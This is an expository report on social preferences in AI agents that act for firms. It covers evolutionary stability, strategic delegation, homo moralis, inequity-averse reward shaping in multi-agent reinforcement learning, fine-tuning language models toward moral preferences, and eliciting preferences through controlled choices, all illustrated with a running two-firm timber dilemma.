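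Mutual defection in the oak market shows how this can happen. Suppose each agent independently has a 10 percent chance of seeing its partner's type, and an entrant defects unless it recognises another entrant. It earns 1 against incumbents, as they do, and an average of 1.29 against another entrant, because sometimes one or both of them cooperate. Even a small chance of recognising its own type therefore raises the entrant's average payoff against other entrants without lowering it against incumbents.

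*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that this exception depends on how much the information reveals. If a signal reveals almost nothing about a partner's preferences, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often players receive the signal. For example, a rating might come out "good" for 51 percent of entrants and 49 percent of incumbents. An entrant that cooperates with any partner rated good will do so in 49 percent of its matches with incumbents, and it loses 1 each time. It rarely meets another entrant, so its gains from those meetings can't make up for the loss. An occasional conclusive test could therefore do more to undermine defection than frequent ratings that reveal little.

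### Secret instructions

Firms that choose their agents deliberately, rather than just keeping the best earners, have the same difficulty. In what economists call strategic delegation, a party appoints an agent with different goals to change how others behave. For example, a proposer in an ultimatum game will offer more if it knows the responder dislikes getting less than the proposer. If this dislike has weight α, the responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 31 percent of the sum for α = 0.8 and 40 percent for α = 2. A firm that only wants money would accept almost nothing if it bargained for itself, so it gains from having an agent with a large α, provided the proposer knows the agent has this preference.

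If the proposer doesn't know which agent the firm has chosen, its offer can't depend on that choice. Given that offer, the firm does best with an agent that accepts whenever accepting leaves the firm better off than refusing. Katz showed more generally in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that when contracts with agents are secret, and the agents create no other difficulties for those who hire them, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the parties had played for themselves.

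*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) distinguishes giving an agent incentives from giving it instructions. A secret instruction such as "reject anything below 40 percent" would work if the proposer expected it. The proposer would offer 40 percent, and the instruction would cost the firm nothing because the agent would never have to reject an offer. But the proposer has no particular reason to expect it, because an instruction to accept any positive offer does equally well if the offer is 40 percent and better if the offer is lower. A firm that thinks low offers are at all likely would therefore choose the second instruction, and a proposer that understands this would offer less.

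These results show that firms can earn more when their agents do not fully share their goals. Sourbut and colleagues show that deployers' welfare in delegation games depends on cooperation between the agents as well as on each agent's alignment with its own deployer. In the oak case, the firms want only profit. Two selfish agents share that goal exactly and make no mistakes, but each firm earns only 1. With two fair agents that trust each other, each firm earns 3, even though the agents prefer a shared 3 to a lone 5 and their firms prefer the 5. A firm that rejected every agent willing to give up profit would therefore reject the fair agent.

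### When like meets like

The argument for selfish agents depends heavily on random matching. Suppose instead that an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the market. In a market of fair agents that always cooperate, a rare selfish entrant earns 1 from its own type and 5 from the others:

1·r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

The fair agents earn 3, so the entrant gains nothing once r is at least 0.5. An entrant that defects only sometimes is harder to keep out. At r = 0.5, an agent that cooperates at random in half its games earns 3.125. For every such entrant to earn 3 or less, r must be at least 2/3.

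The number r measures how much more likely an agent is to meet a given type if it is of that type itself. Frequent meetings between copies of the same agent are not enough to make r high. If 80 percent of firms use the same model and pair up at random, the users of that model meet it 80 percent of the time, but so does everyone else, so r is 0. It could be high if, for example, firms in each region bought from a regional vendor and traded mostly with their neighbours.

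Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out which hidden preferences are stable for each level of sorting. In a working paper of 2012 with the same title, they define *homo moralis* as an individual with the utility function

U = (1 − κ)·π(own action, partner's action) + κ·π(own action, own action)

where π is the individual's material payoff. The second term is what the individual would earn if its partner did the same as it does. The weight κ, the degree of morality, runs from 0 for a selfish individual to 1 for one that considers only what would happen if both acted alike. The stable degree of morality equals r.

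The reason is that a rare entrant meets incumbents with probability 1 − r and its own type with probability r. Its average earnings are therefore (1 − r)·π(own action, incumbents' action) + r·π(own action, own action). *Homo moralis* with κ = r already maximises exactly this quantity, so no entrant can find an action that earns more than the incumbents' own. (Researchers have also trained language models toward these preferences.)

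In the oak case, an agent with these preferences cooperates with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r) if r is between 0.25 and 2/3. The table gives some examples.

| Probability r of meeting one's own type | How often the stable type cooperates | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | Never | 1 |
| 0.4 | 43 percent of the time | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 67 percent of the time | 2.56 |
| 2/3 or more | Always | 3 |

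A small amount of sorting changes nothing in this game, because an agent with a low degree of morality defects just as a selfish one does.

Sorting affects which types spread, but it may not give an individual firm a reason to choose fairness. Suppose Firm A has fair neighbours only because of where its workshop is. It could switch to a selfish agent, keep the same trading partners and earn 5 from each of them. Sorting gives A a reason to keep its fair agent only if the switch would change whom the agent meets, or if A expects its neighbours to copy its choice.

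### Choosing partners

Agents that choose their partners can produce this sorting themselves. In Wang and Wu's model, two agents in a large market can leave their partners for each other if both would gain. Each pair can agree on how to play, and can toss a coin to assign roles, but both must want to keep the agreement.

When types are visible, Wang and Wu find that selfish agents can lose out because they fail to keep to some plans that would be best for the pair. Agents that care only about the pair's total earnings have a different weakness, which is that they accept very unequal shares. Intermediate weights don't solve the problem, since for every altruism weight λ from 0 to 0.5 there is some game in which it is at a disadvantage. The paper identifies two kinds of preferences that never do worse than a competitor:

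- A "morally constrained selfish" agent cares about its own earnings, but only if the pair's total is as high as possible. It values every other outcome at zero.
- A "parochial efficient" agent cares about the pair's total, but only if its partner has the same preferences. It values a match with any other type at zero.

When types are hidden, agents can see a label, such as a vendor's name, and they know what mix of types carries each label. In this case, only the parochial agent is still certain to do at least as well as its competitors.

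Suppose the best plan for a pair of firms is that one harvests and earns 5 while the other replants and earns 2. A morally constrained agent that always has to replant would rather find another of its type and toss a coin for the roles, earning 3.5 on average. But a new partner of a different type might spoil the plan, an outcome the agent values at zero. If it expects every other type to do this, it will give up a sure 2 only if its chance of finding its own type is above 4/7. A parochial agent matched with another type already values its position at zero, so it loses nothing by trying. Wang and Wu prove that parochial agents end up with partners who share their label, and that they cooperate efficiently.

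This would be little help in the forest, where A and B are the only buyers and can't change partners. If B's agent is of another type, a parochial agent values every outcome at zero, so it has no reason to prefer one order to another. The model also leaves out the time and expense of finding new partners. Parochial preferences make more sense for a firm in a large market where its agent can easily leave a partner.

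### What people do

Delegation looks better for cooperation in experiments with people than in the theory of hidden preferences. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes groups that have to contribute to a common effort or face a shared risk of loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated their decisions to an artificial agent. The effect was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. In the mixed groups that succeeded, the people mostly contributed more at an early stage.

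The result is consistent with the theory because the game differs from the oak case. If a group needs a certain total to avoid disaster, even a selfish member may want to contribute when the total would otherwise fall short. Reaching the total can then be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so people may have chosen cooperative agents without being generous.

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates a different kind of control, in which one inherited trait sets how often a player contributes to a common pot and another sets how often its AI neighbours do. Players in groups of five chose whether to put in one unit, and the pot was multiplied and shared equally. AI agents replaced some of each player's neighbours. Players with higher earnings left more descendants. The researchers ran each condition 100 times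 and examined behaviour after 10,000 generations, according to *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* (The Brighter Side of News).

The players evolved to make their AI neighbours contribute while contributing nothing themselves, unless the multiplier was high enough that contributing benefited them anyway. The AI agents' contributions came out of the agents' own payoffs, not the players'. Firm A, by contrast, bears the loss when its own agent holds back. The AI neighbours are more like B's agent, which A would always like to be generous. The simulation therefore illustrates what deployers want from other people's agents better than what they want from their own.

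Hintze and Adami also tried AI agents that copied the player. If a fraction ρ of a player's k neighbours are copying agents, its decision to contribute brings in ρk further units on average. It gets back an equal share of this larger amount, so contributing pays if

multiplier ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

With four neighbours, the multiplier must be at least 5 if none of them copy, about 1.67 if half do, and 1 if all do. By contrast, AI agents that always contributed made no difference to the players' behaviour. Copying works much like the sorting in Alger and Weibull's model, because a player that contributes ends up among other contributors.

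The study later appeared in *npj Complexity*. A university notice, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), presents it as showing that AI agents can override natural human greed, but no people took part in the study. The result also assumes that AI agents can observe and copy players perfectly.

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested how people respond when others might have help from AI. In an online experiment, groups of four played a public goods game once. Each member had 20 tokens, and every token in the common pot returned 0.4 to each member. The comparison is between participants who could not use AI themselves and differed only in what they knew about the others. Those who knew that nobody could use AI contributed 9.53 tokens on average, while those who knew that other members might use it contributed 7.39, or 22 percent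 less. (The paper's figure of 29 percent takes the lower number as the base.)

The same participants then played a game in which the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's return from the common project. Average effort was 10.4 hours when others might use AI and 12.62 hours when nobody could. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected effort in this game to be higher when others might use AI advice, because better-informed players might trust each other to reach the best outcome.

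The share of participants who were willing to match others' contributions stayed about the same, which suggests that their preferences hadn't changed much. But they felt more distant from group members who might use AI, and they had lower expectations about what others would do or consider appropriate. This resembles the earlier case of fair agents that defect because they doubt their partners. People made all the decisions in the experiment, with AI available only as an adviser, so the size of the effect may be different for autonomous agents.

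Telling people that AI is involved may not help either. Atella-Suri and Kube cite work by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) in which an AI took over one side's decisions in several games. Fairness, trust and cooperation fell when the other side knew this, but not when it was unsure whether it faced a person or an AI. This does not contradict Dekel and colleagues, whose result is about seeing a partner's preferences, because a person who learns that a partner is a machine still knows very little about whether it is fair.

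### Where learned agents differ from the models

Evolutionary models usually allow any preferences to appear, so if selfishness is advantageous, selfish agents will enter. Firms buying AI agents, however, may have only a few to choose from. If all the vendors offer only fair agents, fairness could last longer than evolutionary models imply, even when preferences are hidden. But this protection is weak if a firm can make a fair agent behave selfishly by changing its instructions.

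The stability results also concern small groups of entrants, but a vendor's update can change the preferences of half the market at once. The oak market might be stuck in mutual defection because a few fair agents can't change what others expect. If an update made 90 percent of agents fair, and everyone knew it, the agents could start cooperating immediately. Selection would then begin to favour the remaining selfish agents.

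Individuals in the models also play an equilibrium without error, whereas an AI agent's earnings depend partly on its skill at forecasting demand or negotiating. A firm that keeps its best earner may therefore be selecting mainly for competence. A fair agent could earn more than a less competent selfish one, but it would need a large advantage in skill. In the market where 90 percent of agents always cooperate, a selfish agent earns 4.6 on average and a fair one 2.7, so the selfish agent could lose a third of its earnings to mistakes and still earn more.

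Selection may favour different agents if partners meet repeatedly. Suppose each pair stays together for ten seasons, and each agent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 each. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a defector earns 5 in the first season and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total, while its partner earns 9. Two defectors earn 10 each. A firm that compares ten-season totals will find tit-for-tat more profitable as long as more than one agent in 17 plays it.

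A firm that tries each agent for only one season against a tit-for-tat partner would reach the opposite conclusion, because the defector earns 5 and the tit-for-tat agent 3. Even over ten seasons, tit-for-tat is not the most profitable choice if everyone knows when the contract ends. An agent that cooperates for nine seasons and defects in the last would earn 32 against a tit-for-tat partner, while a tit-for-tat agent would earn 30. If A and B expect to share the forest indefinitely, there is no known last season to exploit, so A has reason to judge its agent by what it earns over many seasons with the same partner.

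## Training social preferences into an agent

If Firm A wants a fair agent, it can train one by reinforcement learning, in which the agent adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into what it does) to collect more reward over time. If A's profit is the only reward, training favours whatever earns A the most, so the developer adds a term to the reward for how the other agents are doing. A firm that uses a language model can instead describe the social preference it wants in the model's instructions, or train the model further on examples of the desired choices.

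### A social term in the reward

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but in a long game rewards arrive at different times. An agent that got a load of oak today isn't really ahead of one that got its load yesterday. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by comparing running totals in which older rewards count for less. Agent i's total, called its reward trace, is

eᵢ now = d × (eᵢ one step earlier) + (i's latest reward)

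where d is a number below 1. If d is 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the trace immediately, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 a step after that. The agent then learns from

latest reward − α × (average of max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0)) − β × (average of max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0))

where the averages run over all the other agents j. Suppose one agent has a trace of 6 and four others have traces of 2. With β = 0.05, the leader loses 0.2 of its reward at every step until the gap changes.

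Because the penalty repeats, these weights are on a different scale from α and β in a single season. With d = 0.9, a reward of 1 earned while an agent is ahead of everyone brings later penalties that add up to about 10β. A β of 0.1 therefore cancels the reward's value, compared with a β of 1 in the single-season formula.

Kevin McKee and colleagues brought social value orientation into this kind of training in 2020. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to its distance from it. The tangent of the agent's current angle is the others' average trace divided by its own. The leader in the example has an angle of about 18 degrees, 27 degrees short of a 45-degree target. It could reach the target by throwing away 4 units, although nobody would benefit. Under the weighted sum that Mohamed and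 colleagues use, the same waste would only lower the agent's reward, so two vendors could both describe an agent as trained to 45 degrees and mean different preferences.

The two halves of inequity aversion, aversion to being ahead (β) and aversion to being behind (α), have different effects. In Clean Up, the game with the polluted river, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and nothing for cleaning. An agent that only eats gets ahead, so aversion to being ahead makes it do some of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents have to leave some uneaten. Each agent can also fire a beam that reduces its own reward by 1 and that of the agent it hits by 50. Aversion to being behind gives agents a reason to fire at those that take more. According to Mohamed and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues showed that it sustains punishment in that game.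 In the forest, a large β would be useful for shared replanting, and a large α for retaliation against over-ordering.

The formula shapes the agent only during training. Afterwards, the policy acts on what the agent observes, without calculating anyone's trace. A therefore deploys a set of learned responses, which may not fit the formula in situations that didn't come up in training.

Calculating the traces also requires every other agent's reward, which Firm B has no reason to share.

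### Judging others by one's own rewards

The method that Mohamed and colleagues published in October 2026 replaces the missing rewards with estimates, which each agent makes by applying a model of its own rewards to what it sees others do. The agent adds up these estimates in a trace for each of the other agents and uses the traces in an ordinary social term. Some versions also add a look-ahead, an estimate of what the other agent is about to gain. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, even though apples will soon grow for it.

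An agent that spends all its time cleaning might forget how much reward an apple gives, so each agent keeps retraining its model on up to 2,048 of its own past rewards. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model is still inaccurate.

The estimates can enter learning in two places. Each agent has a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Actions that turn out better than the critic expected become more likely. One option is to put the social term into the reward, so that it changes both the critic's expectations and the policy. The other is to leave the reward alone and change only the policy update. The agent then scores how much better than expected things went for itself and, using its own model and critic, for the others. For a benevolent agent, which simply values the others' average outcome, the update uses

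own score + weight × (average score of the others)

Benevolence generally worked better when added to the update, and inequity aversion worked only when added to the reward. In the update, inequity aversion shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores when the agent is ahead, but it doesn't penalize the agent, so the agent has no reason to give up its lead.

Mohamed and colleagues tested the method in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a third game, Escape Room. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, three agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 each, and every agent at the door then earns 10. The best total is 20 − 3 = 17, with the other two agents at the door. The table shows the group's total and the poorest agent's return, averaged over eight training runs that were not used to choose the settings.

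| Type of learner | Escape Room, 5 agents | Clean Up, 5 agents | Commons Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | −0.25 / −0.25 | 248 / 5 | 211 / 28 |
| Benevolent, sees others' rewards | 17 / −1 | 1,530 / 0 | 657 / 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 15.75 / −1 | 1,286 / 83 | 416 / 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, sees others' rewards | 17 / −1 | 964 / 96 | −1,935 / −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 17 / −1 | 1,353 / 252 | 271 / 0.3 |

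The totals show that agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. They are weaker evidence of which preference the agents learned, because benevolence and inequity aversion can both produce high totals. The division of work in Clean Up is better evidence. The two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning when the agents were benevolent and saw the true rewards, and 51 percent when the agents were inequity-averse and used estimates. An equal share would be 40 percent. The formulas predict such a difference, since benevolence does not penalize an agent for earning less than the others.

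In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with the true rewards. This doesn't show that the estimates themselves helped, because the agents with estimates also had the look-ahead, which by itself roughly doubled their production. Mohamed and colleagues think that agents with the true rewards misjudged the cleaners as badly off and stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong, but they did not test this explanation directly.

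Commons Harvest was the exception to the generally good results. Agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, up to 744 apples for those with a social value orientation. The reward model was weakest in this game. It used image features that the policy had learned for other purposes, and the penalty of 50 for being hit dominated what the model learned. But most of the group gained little from the extra production. One benevolent agent with the true rewards took about 560 of its group's 657 apples. Aversion to being behind can also lead agents to fire at one another, and inequity-averse agents with the true rewards scored far below zero as a result.

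An even division of apples in Commons Harvest is not evidence that agents care about each other. In a control, agents had no information about the others and only had their own rewards rescaled. They collected 302 apples in total, and the poorest agent received 31, more than the poorest received under any social preference.

In Escape Room, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost 1 each time. To address this, Mohamed and colleagues added a ledger of each agent's estimated returns over past episodes, which reduces the value of further gains to an agent that has been ahead. With the ledger, the poorest of five inequity-averse agents gained 1.27 on average, but the group's total fell to about 13. The agents shared the losses but did not coordinate their turns. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so exactly three did so in about 18 percent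 of episodes, as expected if they chose independently.

When each agent could see only a small window around itself, inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead harvested nothing in Clean Up. Their estimates of past rewards were still accurate, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but the look-ahead was inaccurate in unfamiliar parts of the map. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the update still produced about 1,280 apples.

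A and B may also value oak differently in the forest. In a variant of Clean Up, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, so the others' estimates of their rewards were wrong. The poorest agent was still better off in the groups that used estimates than in the groups that saw the true rewards: 101 against 1 with benevolence, 224 against 117 with inequity aversion, and 121 against 16 with social value orientation. But the agents that could see the difference in values didn't act on it either. In every group, the two agents ate about as many apples as the rest and ended with about twice the return. The experiment therefore doesn't show how wrong estimates affect agents that would respond to the difference if they knew about it.

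With this method, agents no longer see each other's rewards, but they still receive each other's observations and actions during training, and Firm B might refuse to share those too. The model cannot assign value to events that never earn its own agent a reward. Mohamed and colleagues also tuned and trained the agents separately for each game, so the results don't show whether an agent that learned to share cleaning would share anything else.

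### Fairness between unequal agents

Inequity aversion rests on the assumption that a gap in rewards reflects a difference in behaviour. Demir and colleagues show that relying on this assumption can encourage defection when agents start from unequal positions. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma, the second prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, the first prisoner serves 1 year and the second serves 6. If the second defects while the first cooperates, the first serves 3 years and the second serves 5, which narrows the gap from five years to two.

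An inequity-averse second prisoner gets a utility of −6 − 5α from cooperating and −5 − 2α from defecting, where α is the strength of its aversion to being behind. Defecting takes a year off its sentence and reduces the gap between the prisoners' sentences from five years to two, so a higher α makes defection more attractive. An agent for a furniture maker with thinner margins than its rival might over-order for the same reason.

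The remedy is to compare agents on their own scales. Each trace becomes

(current trace − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

On a scale from 0 for each prisoner's worst outcome to 1 for its best, mutual cooperation gives both prisoners 0.67. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 1 and its victim 0, so the gap in scores now appears when only one defects. A weakness of using past results to set the scale is that an agent that has had only poor seasons scores 1 as soon as it matches the best of them.

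Demir and colleagues also had the developer set a weight for each agent, so that agents with more influence over the environment have stronger social terms. They limited the information agents need, too. An agent learns directly how well others are doing only when it can see them, and for the rest it uses the latest figures held by the agents it can see. This works without a central record, but the agents still have to share information based on their rewards, and B's agent could misreport its own.

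One test used Coins, a game for two agents, each with its own colour. An agent gains from collecting any coin, but taking one of the other's colour makes the other agent lose more than the taker gains. In the unequal version of the game, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Learners without a social term collected coins of both colours and ended with average returns of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion led to some cooperation, mainly from the low earner. The corrected form led both agents to collect only their own coins.

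In a ten-agent version of Harvest, each agent can remove another from the game for 25 steps. When half the agents earned three times as much per apple as the rest, ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily that they stopped moving. With a 45-degree target, both groups fired equally often, but high earners were out of the game for longer, which suggests that low earners aimed at them to narrow the earnings gap. The corrected version eliminated this difference.

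An ordinary desire for apples wouldn't explain why low earners singled out high earners. The targeting indicates that the agents had learned the preference in the formula, and that the formula was wrong for the situation. The evidence for the corrected version comes from the same games in which the agents trained, where cooperation appeared faster and the two kinds of agents behaved more alike.

### Combining altruism and fairness

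Inequity aversion is indifferent between two equal divisions only if they are equally large, but it gives an agent little reason to do unpaid work that would mostly help others. A plain altruism weight has the opposite defect, since it puts no value on equality. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two. (The paper carries the notice of a 2022 conference but became public in July 2026.) With x for the agent's own return, y for the other's and λ for the altruism weight, their formula for two agents is

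U = [(1 − λ)·x^ρ + λ·y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1, the formula is the ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, unequal outcomes lose value. With λ = 0.5 in the oak case, mutual cooperation is worth 3 at any ρ, while exploiting a cooperator is worth 2.5 at ρ = 1 and 1.25 at ρ = 0.5. The paper describes ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but under its formula, indifference occurs at ρ = 1. The agents apply the formula to returns from the current step onward rather than to past rewards, so an agent that is cleaning now gets credit for the apples it will eat later.

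The main experiment used two agents in Clean Up, with a cleaning beam that failed half the time, λ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. With the combined preference, both agents became regular cleaners in nine of ten training runs. Inequity-averse agents did so in two runs. Agents that maximised their own reward or the group's average reward never did, and instead one agent cleaned while the other ate. The combined preference also produced the most apples, 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for agents that maximised the group's average and 0.14 for inequity-averse ones.

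Wei and colleagues varied altruism and fairness separately. More altruism led to more cleaning, but at the extreme, work and rewards became very unequal. More fairness spread the work and rewards more evenly without changing total cleaning. In Harvest, altruism prevented the agents from using up the apples, but fairness did not fully prevent it even at ρ = −10. Seeing behaviour change as predicted when a parameter is varied is better evidence of an acquired preference than a high score at one setting. However, every test took place in the game where the agents had trained, the comparison of methods in Harvest used a single random seed, and the agents could see each other's rewards.

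In the oak case, with λ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, the formula makes cooperating alone worth 0.84 to the agent, nearly as much as mutual defection at 1, and exploiting a cooperator worth only 0.01. The agent would cooperate if it thought its partner at least 5 percent likely to do so, whereas the fair agents described earlier needed to be 83 percent sure. Two such agents would easily reach mutual cooperation. Against a selfish partner, however, A would get nothing for as long as its agent put the chance of cooperation at 5 percent or more.

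### Instructing or fine-tuning a language model

A firm can write instructions for a language model cheaply. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its internal parameters, costs more. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The experiments used a trust game, an ultimatum game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and the model answered each version in 50 separate conversations. In the prisoner's dilemma, unmodified GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time when it moved first and 98 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated, and the payoffs made little difference.

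Lu and colleagues instructed agents by describing the model either as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted as it did. With either description, the agents still cooperated often, and their cooperation was only weakly related to payoffs. But the descriptions lacked the formula and method of calculation that the fine-tuning examples contained. The comparison therefore shows that a short description was not enough, but not how well a detailed one would work. The choice of model can also have a larger effect than either instructions or fine-tuning. Without special instructions, two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in these games, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game.

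Fine-tuning used 400 examples for each of two target preferences. The selfish target is the agent's own expected payoff, and the moral target is Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* utility with κ = 0.5. The examples were sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and each included a worked calculation and the best strategy. The calculations assumed the cooperation rates of people in an earlier experiment, which were 33 percent for first movers, 28 percent for second movers after cooperation, and 11 percent for second movers after defection.

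In one example, a player gets 81 for mutual cooperation, 38 for mutual defection, 90 for exploiting a cooperator and 34 for being exploited. The second mover has a 0.28 probability of cooperating if the first mover cooperates and 0.11 if it defects. For a selfish first mover, cooperation is therefore worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16, and defection is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. The correct answer for the selfish agent is to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, where defection yields more whatever the first mover did. In 80 percent of the examples, the target's best strategy also differed from what other types, such as altruistic or inequity-averse agents, would choose. This selection matters because examples on which all the types agree would teach the model how to act but not why.

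The trained selfish agent correctly defected every time it moved second in the prisoner's dilemma. But it also cooperated every time it moved first, even when defecting had the higher expected payoff. With payoffs of 45 for mutual cooperation, 15 for mutual defection, 90 for exploiting and 10 for being exploited, the agent's stated beliefs implied an expected payoff of about 27 from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many cases in which cooperating first was correct. The agent had apparently learned to cooperate first by default instead of calculating which move was better.

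The selfish preference did not fully transfer to the other two games, which were not in the training data. As the trusted party in the trust game, the agent gave back part of the money 55 percent of the time, although a selfish agent would always keep it because that paid more. In the ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points when refusal left it with 10, whereas a selfish agent would accept.

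The moral agent gave better evidence of having learned its target formula. It cooperated after a partner's cooperation 89 percent of the time overall, but only 32 percent of the time with the payoffs of 45, 15, 90 and 10. Only in that version do two players earn more on average when one exploits the other, (90 + 10)/2 = 50, than when both cooperate, which pays 45. An agent that had only learned to be nice would not have made this exception. The agent did not follow the formula exactly, however. With 55 for mutual cooperation and 20 for mutual defection, it always cooperated after a partner's cooperation, even though exploiting a cooperator still scored higher under the formula.

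Lu and colleagues also estimated the weights that best fit the agents' choices, using a model that included inequity aversion as well as κ.

| Agent | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Selfish, target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, as fitted | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral, target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moral, as fitted | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Training moved the moral agent's κ most of the way to its target, but both agents kept some of GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead, which neither target included. In the oak case, the fitted selfish agent would value exploiting a cooperator at about 3.2 and mutual cooperation at 3, whereas a truly selfish agent would value exploitation at 5. The fitted agent would still defect, but a small change in the payoffs could make it cooperate when its deployer did not expect it to.

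Tests further from the training data gave mixed evidence. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both agents approved of saving more lives. The selfish agent became less willing to buy such a car when its family would be at risk, while the moral agent's willingness stayed the same, which fits both agents' targets.

In a pricing game between two firms, the moral agent set lower prices than the others. Under a prompt that stressed competition, it priced well below the competitive level, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone. These low prices fit the everyday meaning of "moral" but not the formula, under which the agent cares about what would happen if both firms acted alike. If two firms always charge the same price, each earns the most at the monopoly price, so such an agent should charge more than the competitive level. The fine-tuned model may have combined the target preference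 with broader ideas about good behaviour. Prompts also continued to affect both agents' prices, so deployers still need to watch what their instructions imply after fine-tuning.

### Showing a preference instead of describing it

Both approaches require the deployer to know what it wants and to express it. A manager at Firm A might have a consistent sense of how much profit is worth giving up for good relations with B but be unable to put it into words. The manager's past decisions might convey it better.

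In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this idea for attitudes to risk. In an online experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. For each person, the researchers set up two agents with the language model Claude Opus 4.5, without fine-tuning. One received the 13 choices and the other the written instructions. The participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that these would be used to test the agents.

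The agents that had seen past choices correctly predicted 74 percent of the new choices, and those with written instructions predicted 71 percent. Seeing two past choices was enough for an agent to predict as well as one with written instructions. The difference seems to come from how people write, since instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same problems worked about as well as the choices did. The results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

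Predicting a person's new choices tests an acquired preference more directly than any of the training games do, because the agent is judged on whether it matches what the person actually prefers rather than on whether it cooperates. However, the new problems closely resembled the old ones, and the choices didn't affect anyone else's payoff. A preference about how to treat B may be harder to infer from a few decisions, since a past concession, like an offer in an ultimatum game, might have been made out of caution rather than generosity.

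Results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for about half the participants, written instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. When participants chose an agent to act for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. Firm A would do better to keep some of its manager's decisions from both agents and check which one predicts them more accurately.

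## Measuring preferences with controlled choices

Firm A can use elicitation to test its agent before sending it into the forest. Only the agent makes choices in these tests, so it has no reason to give up money out of caution or in the hope of a favour in return. Its choices are therefore better evidence of how it weighs the payoffs themselves.

### Finding a switching point

In each pair below, the first number is the payoff to the agent's own deployer and the second is the other party's. Suppose the agent chooses between (10, 0) and (k, k), and that it refuses the equal split at k = 5 but accepts it at k = 6. Under the inequity aversion formula, (10, 0) is worth 10 − 10β and (k, k) is worth k, so:

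- refusing (5, 5) means that 5 < 10 − 10β, so β is below 0.5
- accepting (6, 6) means that 6 ≥ 10 − 10β, so β is at least 0.4

Altruism explains the same choices equally well. With an altruism weight λ, (10, 0) is worth 10(1 − λ) and (k, k) is still worth k, so the choices imply that λ lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Which explanation is correct matters to A, because only the altruistic agent would keep cooperating with a partner that over-orders.

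A choice between (5, 5) and (5, 8) helps to distinguish an altruistic agent from one that dislikes being behind. The altruistic agent values (5, 8) at 5 + 3λ and takes it, while the other agent values it at 5 − 3α and takes (5, 5). *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) treats altruism as a special case of the inequity aversion formula in which α = −β, so this choice shows whether α is positive or negative.

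A selfish agent is indifferent between (5, 5) and (5, 8), so its choice may depend only on which option comes first. A can avoid such ties by also varying the agent's own payoff. The table shows the smallest k at which each of four kinds of agent accepts each alternative, equal or unequal.

| Agent | (k, k) instead of (10, 0) | (k, 8) instead of (5, 5) | (k, 2) instead of (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
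| Selfish | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Altruistic (λ = 0.45) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Inequity-averse (α = 0.8, β = 0.45) | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Spiteful (α = 0.3, β = −0.3) | 13 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

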